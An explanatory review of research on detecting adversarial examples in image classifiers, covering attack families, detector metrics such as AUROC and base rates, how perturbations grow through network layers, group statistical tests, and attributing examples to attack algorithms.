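# Detecting adversarial examples from their path through a neural network's layers

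## What are adversarial examples, and how is a detector for them judged?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the second one a yield sign. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers like this one, though *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also discusses speech recognition and malware detection.

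Some defences try to make the classifier harder to fool. A detector instead leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise adversarial examples as they arrive, so that the system can refuse to act on them. Many detectors use the numbers that the network's layers produce as they process an input. These detectors can only work if adversarial examples leave a trace in those numbers, a measurable regularity that separates them from clean inputs (inputs that no attacker has altered).

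### From an image to a label

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Carlini and Wagner write the network as F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁, where F₁ takes the input and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. The activations of the last layer, Fₙ, are called logits, and there is one logit zᵢ for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

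The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same method to compute how the loss changes with the input, keeping the weights fixed. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.

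That is enough to state the definition. Take a clean input x with correct label y, and call the attacker's change δ the perturbation. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier no longer outputs y, the size of δ is at most ε, and x + δ is still a valid image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that attackers commonly search for such a δ indirectly, by solving

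maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

where L is the loss and d the number of values in the image. The loss stands in for the label because it changes smoothly, so a search can follow its slope. But a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, say so plainly, and then call every image their attacks produce "adversarial" whether or not the classifier errs on it. That habit causes trouble later, when someone has to count detections.

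The limit ε is the budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Kurakin and colleagues restricted most of their experiments to 16 steps or fewer, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

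The two norms allow different perturbations. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all of them by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7. An L2 budget of 0.5 rules that out, but it lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255. Detection rates at "ε = 0.5" and "ε = 8/255" therefore can't be compared directly. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly, and they use these norms largely because earlier work did.

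Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a single weighted sum, w·x, to argue why eight steps out of 255 can be enough to change the answer. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore increases with the number of inputs, even though the change to each one stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size they would typically shift the sum by less than 2m. This may not be the whole explanation. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, recount Tanay and Griffin's objection that the unperturbed sum w·x also grows with the number of inputs.

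### The attacks and their families

A detector may catch adversarial examples found by one kind of search but miss those found by another, so it is useful to group attacks by their search method.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the standard single-step attack. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). The method is crude but takes little computation. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. An ε of two pixel-value steps halved the network's accuracy, but raising ε to as many as 32 steps reduced it little further.

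Iterative gradient attacks take many small steps. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small FGSM step and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but often starts from a random point within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. BIM and PGD both keep raising the loss after the label has changed, so the correct label often ends up with a very low probability.

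Minimum-perturbation attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes, so its examples sit just across the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

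The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) belongs to the same family. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f falls as the logit of the class the attacker wants overtakes the others, and c balances the two terms. A parameter κ sets how far that logit must lead. At κ = 0 the attack produces a bare misclassification. Higher values produce a confident one but generally require a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used the attack against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image.

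The attacks described so far need the gradient, and so in practice the network's weights, but query-based attacks need only the network's outputs. Square, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), changes a square patch of pixels at a random position, sends the image to the classifier, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead in score. Some attackers see only the final label, without any scores.

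An attacker without the target's weights can also run any of the attacks above on a substitute network and send the resulting images to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on labels that the target returned, then attacked the substitute with gradient methods. The target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84% of the resulting images. The images transfer because separately trained networks tend to err on the same adversarial examples.

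AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines attacks from different families. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a minimum-perturbation attack named FAB, and Square. For a classifier with no detector, robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the attack finds no adversarial example, so adding more attacks can lower it but never raise it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but two, and for 13 it fell by more than 10%. One cause was numerical rounding. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then stops making progress even though adversarial examples exist nearby, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier or detector is safe.

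### What a detector adds

A classifier on its own assigns a label to every input, but adding a detector lets the system reject some inputs instead. The detector computes a score for each input, and the system rejects any input that scores above a chosen threshold. Metzen and colleagues, for instance, attached a small second network to one layer of a trained classifier. This network takes the layer's activations and outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. They had safety-critical, semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm could switch off autonomous operation and call a human.

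At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

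A detector's AUROC depends on the attack it is tested against. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reached 98% against PGD on a CIFAR-10 network, but 89% against Square and 88% against FGSM. Results also depend on which images count as adversarial. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) computes TPR only on attacks that fooled the classifier, about 500 for each budget, and FPR on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Including failed attacks would measure something else, because an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly does no harm if the detector misses it.

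Robust accuracy with detection is a better measure of the system as a whole. It is the share of attacked inputs that the system either classifies correctly or rejects. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, the classifier still labels 300 correctly, and the detector rejects 560 of the other 700. Robust accuracy is then 86%. The remaining 14% fool the classifier and get past the detector, and this share is the bypass rate (counted here over all 1,000 attempts). Robust accuracy with detection needs to be reported with an FPR, because a system that rejects every input scores 100%.

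Papers don't always report this. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a related measure, "end-to-end accuracy", which counts both the clean inputs that the system lets through and classifies correctly and the adversarial inputs that it blocks. Because this measure combines clean and adversarial inputs, it depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

All of these figures depend on what the attacker knows. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence, in the worst case including its weights, and searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues call these attackers static and dynamic, respectively. They consider a dynamic attacker to require the stronger assumption, because a system often has to show users the classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output private.

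An attacker can know the classifier without knowing the detector. Metzen and colleagues' static attacker, for example, has the classifier's full gradient but no access to the detector. So when a paper describes its attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker can read the network's weights, the reader still has to check whether that access includes the detector.

### When adversarial examples are rare

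Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the adversarial inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. Anyone reviewing them would go through more than 50 clean inputs for each adversarial one, and would probably stop paying attention.

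The AUROC gives no hint of this. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with 95% TPR at 5% FPR has an AUROC of 99%. The same assumption shows what a stricter threshold would do for this service:

| FPR | TPR | Caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
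| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

Even at the strictest setting most alarms are false, and the detector now misses 42 of the 100 adversarial examples.

AUROC doesn't account for how rare adversarial examples are, because it compares one adversarial example with one clean input. Training and test sets also often contain a larger share of adversarial examples than a detector would see in use. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) tests on 2,800 benign and 1,200 adversarial inputs. With that second mix, 89% of alarms would be real for a detector with 95% TPR and 5% FPR.

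AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many that are impractical to use. A detector that scores 2% of clean inputs above every adversarial example and the other 98% below every one would have an AUROC of 98%. But at any threshold that keeps the FPR to 1%, it would catch no adversarial examples, because they all score below that top 2% of clean inputs. This is why *NeuroTrace* (2026), which treats detection as a security problem, reports the TPR at 1% FPR and the FPR at 95% TPR alongside the AUROC.

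## What happens to a perturbation as it passes through the layers?

A perturbation changes each pixel value by a few steps, and by the last layer it has changed the network's answer. It has to grow between the input and the last layer, at least relative to the activations around it. Detectors that read the layers can use this growth only if it differs from what happens with clean inputs, so it matters where the growth happens and whether every attack produces it.

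### How a small change grows

A perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the weighted sum described earlier much more than random changes of the same size do. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and an L∞ budget of 0.03, it shifts the sum by 3, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.09. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

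A real layer computes many sums with different weights, and no single perturbation can line up with all of them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) therefore bounds the change in the layer as a whole:

‖δ⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ σ_max(W⁽ˡ⁾) · ‖δ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖₂

Here δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the difference between layer l's activations for the adversarial example and the clean input, and σ_max(W⁽ˡ⁾), the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any vector. Because this is an upper bound, a spectral norm above 1 makes amplification possible but doesn't guarantee it, although the same source concludes that such a layer always amplifies the perturbation. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second has a spectral norm of 2. Five such layers increase a change of 0.1 in the first number to 3.2 but shrink the same change in the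 second to about 0.003.

How much a perturbation grows depends as much on its direction as on the layers. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) shows this in a residual network, whose units each add their output to their input. It compares successful FGSM perturbations with random noise of the same magnitude, and the adversarial changes grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply towards the end. The adversarial changes grew there, even though fewer directions could grow than earlier in the network, because they had lined up closely with the direction that the last unit stretches most.

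The weights magnify the perturbation. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, attribute the magnification to the non-linear function that each layer applies, but the usual function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two values further apart. The non-linearity does affect which directions get through. This complicates the argument from a single sum, which treats the network as roughly linear around the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption. A network of this kind is exactly linear within certain regions of its input space, and its slope can change where they meet. The paper found that the clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, with more boundaries between them than along a random direction. It treats this as falsifying the linear explanation. I think that is too strong, because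 the number of boundaries doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one, but the linear estimate clearly isn't exact.

Untrained networks can also amplify perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for fully connected networks with random weights, a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension grows.

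Shrinking the perturbation before it enters the network may not help much. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) measures the distance between the activations for clean and attacked images, layer by layer, in several image classifiers. A denoiser in front of the classifier reduced the perturbation, but the layers then amplified what was left to a similar level.

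### From the original class to the wrong one

We can't tell from the size of the change what the altered image has come to resemble. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, start from the attacker's two aims. The image must still look like its original class, so its activations in the early layers should be close to those of that class. It must also receive the attacker's chosen label, so its activations in the late layers should be close to those of the target class. At some layer in between, the activations must shift from the original class to the target class.

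Papernot and McDaniel similarly argue that if the network misclassifies an input, at least one layer must have moved it out of the correct class, where it "by definition" began. Their argument assumes that the early layers already sort images by class, which they mostly don't.

To test the idea, Katzir and Elovici gave each layer its own simple classifier. For any image, the classifier finds the five clean images with the most similar activations at that layer and outputs a label based on theirs. Each image gets one label per layer, and they counted how often the label switched from one layer to the next, a count later used as a detector score. They used a six-layer network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a 34-layer network for CIFAR-10, and attacked both with CW, choosing a random target class for each image.

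Clean images switched labels fairly often in the early layers and less and less towards the end, as the network separated the classes. On MNIST, adversarial examples stood out because they switched in the last layers, where clean images rarely do. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples switched at a much higher rate than clean images through most of the network, so many of them probably moved among several classes rather than switching once from the original class to the target. The switch counts can't confirm this, because they don't record which class the label changed to.

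The size of the perturbation had almost no correlation with how unusual the label sequence was (0.009). That is encouraging for detection, since a smaller perturbation wouldn't necessarily make the sequence less unusual. But clean images that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified also switched labels often, particularly in the last ten layers. The network got only 6.3% of clean images wrong, yet these made up 30–40% of the false alarms. Late switching therefore seems to be partly a sign that the network is making a mistake, whether or not the image is adversarial.

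### Does the last layer change more than the first?

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, made a formal claim about growth and called it a theorem. Write a₁ for the output of the first layer and aₙ for the output of the last. For an adversarial example x + δ made from x, they claim that

d₁ = ‖a₁(x + δ) − a₁(x)‖∞ < dₙ = ‖aₙ(x + δ) − aₙ(x)‖∞

The argument starts from the attacker's objective of maximising the loss within a small perturbation budget. If the network is accurate, its output on the clean image is close to the correct answer, so maximising the loss amounts to pushing the output as far as possible from its clean value. The attack therefore keeps the change small at the input and makes it large at the output. The last step of the proof is the assertion that a perturbation aligned with the weights grows as it moves through the layers.

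That step assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove. The journal version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), presents the same inequality as a conjecture. The conjecture is based on the explicit assumption that the first layer's output stays close to its clean value, because the attacker has to keep the change to the image unnoticeable.

Taken literally, the inequality can't hold for every network. The last layer outputs class probabilities, so dₙ can never exceed 1, but the first layer's activations have no fixed scale. Suppose d₁ is 0.05 and dₙ is 0.9, which satisfies the inequality. If the layers use the usual non-linearity, ReLU, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and dividing the second layer's weights by 100 doesn't change the network's output for any input, so the same attacks still work. But d₁ is now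 5, so the inequality fails.

A fair comparison has to divide each layer's change by the size of its activations. Mumcu and Yilmaz do this in their empirical check, using

‖a(x + δ) − a(x)‖₂ / (‖a(x + δ)‖₂ + ‖a(x)‖₂)

which always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when someone rescales a layer. They also replace the class probabilities with the activations of the layer just before them. On ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, with ImageNet photographs and PGD, the relative change was larger in the late layer than in the first, as they had conjectured.

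I find this version of the claim plausible, but the check covers only one network and one attack, PGD, which favours the claim. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which pushes the late activations far from their clean values. A minimum-perturbation attack such as DeepFool may change them much less, and none of the seven attacks in the 2024 preprint's experiments is of that type.

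### Do a few layers account for most of the growth?

The conjecture compares only the two ends of the network. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look at every step in between. They measure the mean squared change per activation at each layer, d_k, and then the growth from one layer to the next:

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

The denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The "A Few Large Shifts" assumption has two parts. At least one growth factor A_k should exceed the largest growth expected from harmless changes to an image, and a few of the A_k should make up a substantial fraction of their total. For example, if the growth factors were 10, 1, 1 and 1, the largest would account for 77% of the total, compared with 25% for each of four equal factors.

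Yun and colleagues tested this on four networks and three image datasets. They set a reference bound for each step using random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. Of the images altered in these harmless ways, 3.6% exceeded the bound at any step, compared with 87.5% of images altered by FGSM, PGD, CW or AutoAttack. For the attacked images, the largest growth factor averaged 70% of the total.

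Part of the large gap between 3.6% and 87.5% may come from the choice of harmless changes. Flipping a photograph alters many pixels by far more than eight steps out of 255. A change that starts out so large has less room to grow, so its growth factors will tend to be small whatever the network does. Random noise of the same size as the attack, as in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, would be a better comparison. A weakness of the 70% figure is that it adds up raw growth factors without dividing by the reference bounds, so a layer that enlarges every change, harmless or not, can account for most of the total.

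The paired test needs the clean original, which a detector never has, so Yun and colleagues also built profiles from single images. They trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct each intermediate layer's activations from the final layer's, and recorded the error at each layer. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the errors were fairly even across the layers for clean images but had one or a few sharp peaks for several attacks.

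The assumption seems to fit some attacks better than others. A detector score that rises with both the average error and its concentration in a few layers had an AUROC of at least 99.9% against FGSM, CW and AutoAttack, but 96.9% against PGD and 85.4% against Square. Smoother error profiles for PGD and Square would explain the lower AUROCs, but so would smaller errors overall. FGSM was also allowed a larger perturbation (0.05) than PGD (0.02). Some CW and AutoAttack images stayed within the harmless bound at every step. Yun and colleagues call the assumption "setting-dependent" and don't assign particular attacks to particular layers.

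### Why the early layers still matter

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found that retraining the early layers protects a network better than retraining the late ones, even if most of the growth happens late. They divided several networks into six modules, then reset and retrained some of the modules while keeping the rest frozen. They used either conventional training or adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made against the network as it learns.

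Siddiqui and Breuel found that on CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the early modules of a conventional network made it much more robust to PGD, while retraining only the late modules did not. Conversely, when they took an adversarially trained network and retrained just its first two modules conventionally, it lost its robustness but kept nearly all its accuracy on clean images. In a finer test on an 18-layer network, the first layer gave the largest single gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. The important region was deeper for larger images. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered a great deal, though Siddiqui and Breuel tested only one network there and used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute.

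*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by adding adversarial noise to the hidden layers during training. Noise in the early layers affected accuracy more than noise in the late ones, and adding it only to the early layers was enough to improve robustness.

One explanation is that a change made early has more layers left to amplify it. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) shows that a change of size ε at layer l can move the logits by at most K_l·ε, where K_l is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can stretch a change. K_l is typically larger for earlier layers. This explains the noise experiments well, since the experimenter chooses the layer where the noise enters, but I don't think it explains the retraining result. An attacker's perturbation always enters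 at the pixels and passes through every layer. If five layers each double it, it grows 32-fold, and stopping the growth at any one of them, first or last, would cut that to 16-fold.

The better explanation is probably that the late layers receive activations they can no longer sort correctly. Siddiqui and Breuel plotted activations from clean and adversarial images after each of four blocks of ResNet-50. The two groups already differed noticeably after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. The plots were made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances, so the size of the gap doesn't reliably measure how far apart the groups are. If the early layers have already mixed a false signal with the real one, a later layer may be unable to suppress the false signal without losing some of the real one.

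On this reading, the findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Mumcu and Yilmaz compare the size of the change at two layers, and Yun and colleagues measure how fast it grows between neighbouring layers. Siddiqui and Breuel use retraining to identify which weights have to change to stop the attack from working. A perturbation can be small in the first layers and still be distinctive there, since thousands of tiny coordinated changes form a pattern that random noise wouldn't. It can then grow sharply at a few later steps, even though the early layers are the place to stop it.

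When Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the plots with adversarially trained networks, the clean and adversarial activations largely overlapped and shared many peaks. Some attacks still succeeded against those networks, probably by moving an image's activations to values that are normal for another class. A detector that looks for unusual activations would have far fewer to detect in these networks.

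## Does the way an adversarial example was made leave a trace?

An attack can leave two kinds of trace. Any perturbation that makes the network output a wrong label has to change the activations somewhere. An error trace is a regularity that follows from this alone, while an algorithm trace comes from the particular way an attack searches for a perturbation. A new attack would also have to leave any error trace, but it may not share an algorithm trace with older attacks.

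The late label switches that Katzir and Elovici counted may be a trace of the error, since clean images that the network misclassified showed them too. Traces of the algorithm are easier to list. If each pixel value can change by at most 8, an FGSM perturbation consists almost entirely of +8s and −8s. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between classes, and so does CW at its lowest confidence setting. Square leaves patches with sharp edges. An algorithm may also put most of its perturbation into fine detail, which would show up as unusual high frequencies in the image. None of these traces is necessary for fooling the network. An attacker can vary the step size or continue past the boundary, and the label will usually still be wrong.

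If an attack with budget ε starts from a correctly classified image, the straight line from that image to the adversarial example crosses a boundary. Both images therefore lie within ε of that boundary, so being that close to it isn't an error trace. Closeness could separate the two only if the attack routinely stopped right at the boundary, and PGD, for one, doesn't.

### Testing a group of inputs

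*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial examples must differ statistically from clean inputs. A classifier labels most inputs from its training distribution correctly, so if adversarial examples came from the same distribution, it would label most of them correctly too. This establishes only that the classifier errs far more often on adversarial examples. A defender who could check directly whether the classifier was wrong about an input wouldn't need a detector, and the difference may not appear in anything the defender can measure.

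Grosse and colleagues looked for it with a two-sample test, which asks whether two groups of inputs could have come from the same distribution. They measured how far apart the groups were with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are inputs from the clean group, y and y′ are inputs from the suspect group, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both groups come from the same distribution, an input is on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of its own, and the three terms cancel out.

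Even if both groups came from the same distribution, chance would keep the measured MMD from being exactly zero. To allow for this, the test pools the two groups, then randomly splits the pool and recomputes the MMD many thousands of times. It flags the suspect group if fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD as large as the original.

Grosse and colleagues ran the test on the raw inputs rather than activations. They looked for the smallest group that the test flagged in all 200 repeats. On MNIST, 50 examples were enough for FGSM, and 10 were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels one after another, required 100. Groups of 10 to 50 were enough on datasets of Android malware and medical measurements. The test flagged about 5% of clean groups, as intended.

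The MMD test failed against an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. On MNIST, even 500 of these examples weren't enough for the test to detect them, although they fooled the decision tree. Their MMD from the training images was 0.10, about the same as for unaltered images. FGSM with ε = 0.275, which changes each pixel by up to about 70 levels out of 255, gave 0.60, and blurring the images gave 1.02. So the MMD on raw pixels seems to reflect how much the images have changed more than whether they fool a classifier.

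A defender who flags a group still doesn't know which of its inputs are adversarial. A difference too small to identify a single input can still be clear across a group. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve, and adversarial examples score half a standard deviation higher on average. At an FPR of 5%, a detector that checks inputs one at a time would catch only 13% of the adversarial examples. The average score of 50 inputs varies about a seventh as much as a single score, so a test on that average would catch 97% of groups made up entirely of adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues tried the test on single inputs, along with some simple outlier tests, and found that many of these methods worked poorly with so many pixel values. They then retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. The retrained classifier can flag individual inputs, but it has to learn the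 extra class from known attacks.

Even for groups, the test depends heavily on the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own CW attack, without adapting the attack to evade it. The test didn't flag a group of 100 MNIST images or even 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. CW's perturbations on MNIST had an average L2 length of about 2, while FGSM's at ε = 0.275 can reach 7.7. CW fools the network very reliably, so the test had probably been detecting an algorithm trace, namely the size and form of FGSM's changes.

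### Comparing the activations of groups

A test on activations can do better. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use activations from the layer just before the logits. They argue that the MMD responds mainly to a shift in a group's average, whereas adversarial examples may differ in how widely their activations spread and how they react to noise. USAD measures these two properties with separate statistics.

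The variance discrepancy compares how spread out the activations are in the clean and suspect groups. With the similarity function that Zhou and colleagues use, a group's spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its members' activations, so V is close to 0 for a tightly clustered group. The statistic is (V_clean − V_suspect)², which increases as the suspect group becomes either more or less spread out than the clean one.

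The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how activations respond to noise in two groups of inputs. USAD adds random noise to each input several times and computes one covariance matrix per input, which records how the activations vary together. It then compares the two groups of matrices with the MMD formula. A combined score gives less weight to a statistic that varies a lot between clean groups and accounts for any overlap between the two statistics. As before, USAD sets the threshold using random splits of the pooled inputs.

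Zhou and colleagues report power, the share of adversarial groups the test flags, with the FPR set at 5%. On a CIFAR-10 network attacked by PGD with ε = 4/255, USAD flagged every group of 10, while SAMMD, an MMD test that also uses activations, flagged 29%. The spread statistic alone also flagged every group, and the noise statistic alone flagged 49%. With groups of 50 and ε of at least 4/255, USAD flagged nearly every group for FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

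These groups contained only adversarial examples. When 40 of the 50 inputs were clean, USAD's power fell to 35%, while the spread statistic alone still reached 78%. Adversarial examples may be far rarer in real traffic. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, as in the earlier example of a service, 95% of random groups of 50 contain none. Group tests are therefore suited to detecting an attacker who sends many adversarial examples close together. Zhou and colleagues point out that USAD tests whether two distributions are equal, so a harmless change in the inputs, such as a new camera, could also trigger it.

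The noise statistic may partly measure an algorithm trace. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial examples to react more strongly to noise because they tend to lie near a boundary, but PGD keeps moving an example after it crosses one. That may be why this statistic was the weaker of the two against PGD. The spread statistic is a better candidate for an error trace, since it worked on its own against all five attacks at budgets of 6/255 or more. But those attacks all rely largely on gradients, so their examples may also share traces of how they were made.

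### A trace that came from MNIST

The data set sometimes causes what looks like a trace. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector that uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from the most to the least variation among clean images. They found that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last patterns, which clean images barely use.

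Carlini and Wagner saw the same large difference on MNIST and looked for its cause, in a study where they also defeated ten detectors with attacks designed against them. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 frame, so the pixels around the edge are black (a value of 0) in almost every clean image. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An attack that can change any pixel makes some border pixels slightly brighter, which makes the weights on those patterns much larger.

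Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame. The trace appeared on MNIST because the attacks changed every pixel, including border pixels that never vary in the original images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could probably avoid detection by leaving the border black. A detector that works on MNIST may therefore depend on a black border that most images don't have.

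### Can a classifier tell which algorithm made an example?

If each algorithm leaves its own trace, a classifier should be able to learn to identify which algorithm made an example. Researchers call this attribution. In three studies, the classifier uses pixel values rather than activations.

Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, trained a small convolutional classifier to tell FGSM, DeepFool and CW attacks apart. They kept only the sets of attacked images that were effective at fooling the target network, and gave the classifier only the altered images.

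In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) used an 18-layer residual network to sort images into six classes: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of CW, a patch attack, and clean. The perturbation is much fainter than the image itself, so they trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image. They subtracted this reconstruction from the input to estimate the perturbation, then gave the classifier both the estimate and the input image.

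Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) estimated the perturbation more simply in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. They compressed the altered image as a JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from the altered image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the difference contains that detail, including much of the perturbation. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, had to identify both the attack algorithm and its budget. The 17 classes were FGSM, Square and two versions of PGD, each with four budgets, plus a patch attack.

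| Study and images | Chance | Image alone | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 33% | 50–78% | – | – |
| Dotter and colleagues, MNIST | 33% | 66–100% | – | – |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17% | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 17% | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, ImageNet subset | 6% | 54.8% | 85.05% | 99.4% |

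All of these accuracies are well above chance, so the algorithms clearly leave traces. The traces are hard to identify from the image alone and much easier to identify after most of the picture is removed. Nicholson and Emanuele's accuracy depended heavily on their choice of estimate, because a different reconstruction method, compressed sensing, gave only 55% accuracy.

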